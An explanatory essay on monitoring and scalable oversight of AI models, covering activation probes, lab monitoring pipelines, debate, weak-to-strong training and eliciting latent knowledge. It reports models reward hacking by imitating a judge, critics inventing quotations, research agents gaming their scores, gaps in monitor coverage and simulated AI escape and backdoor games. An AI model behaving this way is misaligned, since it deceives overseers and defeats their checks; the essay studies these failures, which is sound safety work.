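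Those benchmarks cover only some of the possible side effects. A novelist may want the model to write convincingly as a villain, which also requires it to leave its usual character, and it is unclear how capping affects a model's character. Steering during training unexpectedly changed how often models refused requests, even when their general knowledge was intact, so a developer should check for similar changes with capping. Capping also left about 40% of the successful jailbreaks working, so it is a poor replacement for blocking where the harm could be severe.

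A probe can also find a fault that steering cannot correct. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes for hallucination gave a useful warning before the model wrote anything, but steering did not correct the answers in any of the seven models tested. In models with more than 410 million weights, the model's own confidence in its output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe. The probe's remaining advantage is that it works before the model writes its first word, so a server could use the warning to look up sources first.

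### Detecting misuse and detecting misalignment

Probes are well suited to detecting misuse because developers can write down what they forbid and pay experts to produce examples. Alfano and colleagues had more than 230,000 harmful passages for training, and their probe was still improving as they added data. No developer has anywhere near that many confirmed cases of a model pursuing a hidden aim. Reward hacking falls between the two because researchers can produce examples of it, as Goodfire did for its probes.

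A misaligned model could also be harder to catch than a dishonest user, because users can affect the activations only through what they write, while the model produces them itself. Training can also change how a model represents an aim, even by accident. Alfano and colleagues list as an open question whether monitoring is robust to models that deliberately evade it.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) reports that useful probes may need very few examples of the behaviour they detect if there are plenty of ordinary ones. However, one of its tasks was detecting spam, which is a simple concept for a language model. When the researchers used a language model to generate more examples of spam, some were very similar. The paper warns that if examples of a superintelligence's misalignment could come only from the superintelligence itself, people could not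 easily check their quality.

Another approach is to choose individual neurons, without using labels, according to what activates them and what they add to the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they chose generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even a weaker detector might be useful for hidden aims, where no good labels exist, but someone would have to recognise the right neurons.

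OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the system the company already uses to monitor its internal traffic for misalignment. Activation probes form the first layer, "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. Putting an imperfect detector first is sensible because later layers can correct its false alarms. But if those layers examine only what the probes flag, they cannot catch anything the probes miss.

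Anthropic has relied on text to monitor its models for misalignment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) quotes the company's account of its safeguards up to mid-July 2026, in which Claude models read the prompts, outputs and written reasoning from much of the company's internal use. A second stage reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, compared with 100 in the example above. But in two cases it also discards most of the correct alarms, while the second check in the example loses only a tenth of them. Human researchers then review about 50 transcripts a week. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, Anthropic will have a stronger reason to add the white-box methods that its interpretability team now prioritizes.

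A monitor also has to run on the traffic it is supposed to cover. For almost a year, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on conversations with some contractors giving feedback on its models, because the traffic carried an "internal use" flag. A more accurate probe would not have closed this gap, which involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's misalignment monitors skip steps in which the model uses no tools, though a model could plan something harmful or try to persuade a user in such a step.

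### Who outside the developer can look

Customers of a closed model have to trust the developer's account of what its probes detect. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its activations, and Alfano and colleagues cite Goodfire's work on cyber monitors for Kimi K3. But whoever runs the model can also switch off its probes, so probes on open-weight models are useful to companies that want to supervise their own users and agents, and do little to stop a determined criminal.

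Outsiders can read a closed model's internals only with the developer's permission. Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI will have that kind of access, and Apollo Research also has a pilot there. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that evaluators inside a company check, among other things, whether monitors cover all internal use, whether they would detect an AI system operating without authorisation, and whether the monitors themselves can be trusted, since developers often build them from their own models. An evaluator could check a probe's coverage from the company's records, but would need to run the probe on new cases to measure how many it misses.

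Outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had no access to the model activations. Henry (2026) argues in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the main model seemed unreadable because nobody had read it. He also grants that the tools for reading such long episodes are still at an early stage, so access might not have been enough to explain what the agents were doing.

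## How interpretability and scalable oversight depend on each other

A probe's reliability depends on the judgments used to label its training data, and when it raises an alarm, someone has to decide whether the alarm is justified. Labeling data and reviewing alarms both get harder when a model's work is too difficult for people to check. Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI on such work. The same difficulty affects the model's training, because a judge who rewards wrong answers that look right will teach the model to produce more of them.

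Most research on scalable oversight does not use model internals. Instead, researchers either give a weak judge help from capable models or rely on a capable model to learn more than its weak teacher knows. The results are a good indication of how far people can get with a model's text alone.

### Helping a weak judge

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who is right. A judge who could not find the flaw in a long proof alone might recognise it once one of the systems points to the faulty line.

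Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this in training at Google DeepMind. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge did not have the correct answers. The model in training played two roles, writing solutions in one and criticising them in the other. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the rewards depended on r, the share of votes in the solution's favour:

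solver's reward = r, critic's reward = 1 − r

With six votes out of eight, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert commentary that imitated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in nearly every solution. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. The peak was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore recovered

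(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Holding on to the peak matters more than the extra two points, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The critic also learned to cheat. In early runs, it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the researchers limited them to 150 words. When the judge was weaker, the critic made up quotations from the solution and easily swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will normally teach models to exploit the judge unless someone restricts what the players can do.

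Debate also helps only some judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming problems and logic puzzles, without any training. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique provided most of the benefit. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are plausible.

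People may be better judges than weak models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, even though about half had started with a false belief about the subject. Guessing would give 50%, so they were still wrong very often. Their accuracy did not improve when they heard from only one adviser. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

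In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, AI assistants help people judge a model's work. People first judge work on a task they understand, and train a reward model to predict their judgments. They use the reward model to train an AI system, which then helps them judge a harder task. Those assisted judgments train the next reward model, and the process repeats. To judge a large program, for example, a person might have one assistant summarise it, another write tests and a third look for security holes. Each of these jobs is easier to check than the whole program. But a mistake that people miss at one stage can lead to wrong judgments at the next.

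In studies that Elasky and colleagues cite, critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. The method therefore depends on critics improving faster than the work they judge.

### Learning more than the teacher knows

Weak-to-strong generalisation relies on what the strong model has already learned. A weak model labels the training examples, mistakes included, and the strong model trains on those labels. Researchers measure how much of the performance gap it recovers:

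PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) reports that in the original 2023 study, a GPT-4-level model recovered a substantial part of the gap when taught by a GPT-2-level model.

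Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. But when Anthropic tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, it brought no significant improvement. The agents tended to exploit features of the particular small models and datasets they were given.

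One of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.93, trained a probe on the strong model's activations to find a direction for truth without using any correct labels. It then gave more weight to examples where the probe agreed with the weak teacher. The method had several other components, so it is unclear how much the probe contributed, but it is still a concrete case of interpretability helping a weak supervisor get more out of imperfect labels.

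### How oversight fails as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight breaks down. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an evader. They rated each model separately in the two roles using Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is O and the evader's is E, the overseer wins with probability

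p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − O)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays about as well as anyone can. The slopes of the rising parts determine whether overseers keep up.

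In debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters hardly did, which favours oversight. In a game about hiding a backdoor in a program, evaders improved faster than overseers. However, the stronger models succeeded mostly by writing more working backdoors, which were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

Engels and colleagues also examined nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in a game against an evader of equal general ability, and this advantage shrinks by one point for every point by which the evader is more able. If the overseer faces a model 400 points more able in a single step, it has no advantage left and wins 50% of the time. With two steps of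 200 points, each overseer keeps a 200-point advantage and wins 76% of the time, so the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three equal steps, the overall chance falls to 56%, because each game is easier to win but not by enough to make up for the added chance of failure.

The researchers estimated success in each game for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps.

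| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the result for debate is less reassuring than it looks. As the gap widens further, success in debate approaches 50%, and success in the other games generally keeps falling.

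Even a fairly reliable method would be a concern if people had to use it repeatedly. If each round of oversight fails with probability p and a single failure is permanent, the number of rounds until the chance of still being in control falls to a half is

n = log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

For p = 10%, that is between six and seven rounds.

These games mainly test whether an overseer can know what a model is doing. Wargames also tests whether the overseer can stop the model, but none of the games tests whether people could correct the model afterwards. The evaders misbehaved because the researchers told them to, so the percentages don't measure how often a model would try to escape. A model that describes an escape in a role-play might also fail to carry one out. The backdoors were often obvious to people. The calculation also assumes that failures at different steps are unrelated, but a corrupted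 overseer might well pass its faults on.

The study's most important omission for interpretability is that its overseers read only text. In a game that an overseer would otherwise win 9% of the time, a 200-point advantage from access to activations would raise its win rate to 24%. The study's method could measure how much such access helps, but the study did not include that test.

### What a model knows but does not report

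More debate or better assistants might not reveal a fact that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, called the task of finding such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the task with an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted footage looks good.

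One plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the people watching would still see a safe diamond. To predict the footage correctly, the system must in some sense have computed that the camera no longer shows the room.

An obvious remedy is to add a "reporter", an extra output that uses the system's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple scenes where they know the answer. But two different reporters would do well on those scenes: a direct translator, which reports what the system has inferred, and a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, and nobody can supply correct labels for those scenes.

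Mistakes in the labels make training favour the simulator over the direct translator. If people label 1,000 scenes and get 10 wrong in a predictable way, the direct translator matches 990 labels, while the simulator can match all 1,000.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned this argument into a theorem. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every agent that is fully capable at the training task will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the agent may still simulate it if the evaluator would be wrong in some other situation.

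The second part is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that training cannot guarantee honesty if it does not favour some equally capable agents over others, but it does not show how often dishonest agents appear. Real training may favour whichever reporter is simpler, and that could be the honest one. The proof also assumes that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. An advanced model might have concepts that people lack, which would be a further difficulty.

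Weak-to-strong training can likewise teach the student either to use what it knows or to predict what the teacher would say. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) presents a theory in which the teacher's labels draw out features that the student learned in pretraining. But it also cites experiments in which training had to stop early to keep the student from fitting its teacher too closely, and *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* notes that training on too many of the teacher's labels can eventually wipe out the gain. We would expect both findings if longer training pushes the student towards imitating the teacher's errors.

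Attempts to favour the direct translator by looking only at reporters' answers have faced counterexamples. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator ignores much of the system's knowledge. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the system's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage, so its answers vary more without being more honest.

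Reading internals could help because the two reporters compute their answers differently. Researchers could keep the footage the same and change the activations that represent tampering. The direct translator's answer should change, and the human simulator's should not. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback in training, though this again risks making the interpretability tools unreliable. Some evidence suggests that activations hold information of this kind. For instance, Goodfire's probes identified good corrections to factual claims better than the model's own ratings did. But that experiment used labels from a model that could search the web, whereas in the vault researchers would first have to discover which activations represent tampering.

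### Where the probes get their labels

To train a probe for tampering that people cannot see, a developer would want examples of exactly that. One alternative is to train on easy cases and hope that the probe works on hard ones. Another is to use no labels at all. Contrast-consistent search, the method behind the probe in the 0.93 result, takes a statement and its negation and looks for a direction along which the two get opposite, confident scores. If p⁺ is the probe's score for the statement and p⁻ its score for the negation, training minimises

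loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Scores of 0.95 for a statement and 0.05 for its negation give a loss of 0.0025, while scores of 0.5 for both give 0.25. The method can find truth this way because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But many other properties also differ between a statement and its negation, such as whether a person mentioned in the prompt would agree with it.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that this is a serious weakness. They gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note to the prompt saying that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The note lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to classify political statements as true or false,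 nearly all the methods sorted them more by political leaning than by truth.

Another test is closer to monitoring an AI agent. The methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe, as they would be in practice. Only one method, a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, achieved an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on a model with 70 billion weights but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. Any transfer from such simple labels is surprising. Larger models may represent truth in a more general way, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

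*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reported that training without human labels could match or exceed human supervision, even for a general-purpose assistant. Canavan and colleagues did not test that full method, so the two results don't directly conflict. They object that standard benchmarks lack the features that cause failures, such as a property more prominent than truth. In real use, nobody would have the correct answers, so a method could fail unnoticed.

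Scalable oversight could supply better labels for training probes. If debate lets people correctly judge harder cases, a probe can learn from those judgments and apply them to millions of other cases with little compute. Goodfire's feature rewards do this with a stronger model's fact-checks. But the probe also learns the judge's consistent mistakes. If a judge believes invented quotations and labels them as real, the probe will learn to classify them as real too.

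### Trusting an AI interpreter

People also need help interpreting models, because a large model has too many components and produces too much text for a few hundred researchers to study by hand. Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues that the field must use progress in AI to automate its own work, and favours agents that run experiments with interpretability tools.

Such agents are hard to evaluate. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes one that forms a hypothesis about what a model's components do, designs experiments and revises its explanation. On six tasks that human experts had already analysed, the agent seemed about as good as the experts. But its underlying language model could have memorised the published explanations or made an informed guess, and some of the experts' explanations were incomplete or subjective. The paper proposes a test that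 needs no expert explanation, based on whether components can replace one another.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that agents built on stronger models usually came up with hypotheses that fit the evidence. They had more trouble testing them, because they left out necessary experiments or their code failed. The paper recommends using agents as assistants to human researchers and keeping failed experiments visible for review. This seems sensible, since people can easily mistake a plausible explanation for a finding when it hasn't been validly tested.

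An interpreter might also be dishonest. The agents in the weak-to-strong study tried to game their scores, although they were not hiding anything about another model. Anthropic reports that one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose it without consulting the teacher. Another was supposed to predict whether programs were correct, but ran them instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but warns that automated research could become an "alien science" whose results people cannot verify. An interpreter rewarded for convincing people would have a similar incentive to produce explanations that sound good.

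Developers could use a weaker, trusted model as the interpreter, but it might miss what a stronger model is doing, as the overseers did in the games. A model of equal ability would miss less, but if it came from the same training, it might share the other model's faults or not report the ones it finds. Choosing an interpreter is therefore also a scalable oversight problem.

The debate results suggest treating an interpreter's explanations as claims to check, since judges benefited from a critic when they treated its statements that way. If an explanation attributes a model's cheating to certain components, a person can switch them off and see whether the cheating stops. Developers could reward a second interpreter for finding an experiment that contradicts the first one's explanation. They can also plant faults in models and count how many the interpreter finds, as Anthropic did in its auditing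 benchmark.

### How closely to combine them

Researchers disagree about how much oversight should depend on model internals. Sengupta and colleagues want interpretability to be a design principle for aligned AI, used throughout development and not only for diagnosis at the end, mainly because methods that shape outputs can leave deceptive reasoning in place. They would also direct training with human feedback at the internal components responsible for a fault. The vault example supports them in that outputs alone cannot always distinguish an honest reporter from a simulator, but it does not show that current interpretability tools can. Sengupta and colleagues themselves warn that people tend to see the patterns they expect, and that explanations without causal tests may amount to "explanation theater".

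Others expect oversight of outputs and written reasoning to be enough. Debate is one answer to the vault problem, because a second copy of the system would also know about the camera and would earn a reward for exposing the trick. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this view when they told the solver to give wrong answers. Training with a critic overrode the instruction, and the solver's accuracy peaked at about its usual level. This was a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might be much harder to change than one following a prompt.

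The same study contains some of the best evidence against relying on debate alone. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers trained it with correct answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can therefore recognise an error and still fail to convey it to the judge. Two copies of a model might also cooperate to mislead the judge, a possibility that Engels and colleagues left out of their games. Asking the solver to set out its work in numbered steps didn't help either, as accuracy reached a lower peak and then fell quickly.

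*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, without reading its activations, and includes each evaluator's quality in the input. The hope is that the model will later answer as an ideal evaluator would want, using knowledge that ordinary evaluators can't check. But the model never gets feedback from an ideal evaluator, so the method works only if it generalises correctly from the imperfect ones.

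A third view is that interpretability and scalable oversight should stay independent, so that they do not make the same errors. Google DeepMind's team values methods that examine model internals as "decorrelated tools", and considers them better suited to finding out why a model did one particular thing than to proving that it is safe. Others would also keep some interpretability measurements out of training, to use as held-out checks.

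Independence depends on the labels as well as the tools, which makes it harder to achieve. A probe trained on a debate judge's verdicts uses different evidence from the judge but may repeat the judge's mistakes. The weak-to-strong method that scored 0.93 combined a probe with the teacher's labels, which may have made the student more accurate but left the probe less useful for checking the student. A developer could use one set of probes to improve supervision and train another set on labels from a separate source, such as cases that experts had worked out in full.

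Kenton and colleagues' mathematics problems would be good for testing this, since the researchers know the correct answers and the judge does not. They could train one probe on the judge's verdicts and another on answers that people had checked, then count how many wrong solutions each probe detects among those the judge accepted. If both probes missed nearly all of them, reading the activations would add little to that judge's oversight. If only the second probe detected them, the choice of labels would matter more than access to the activations.
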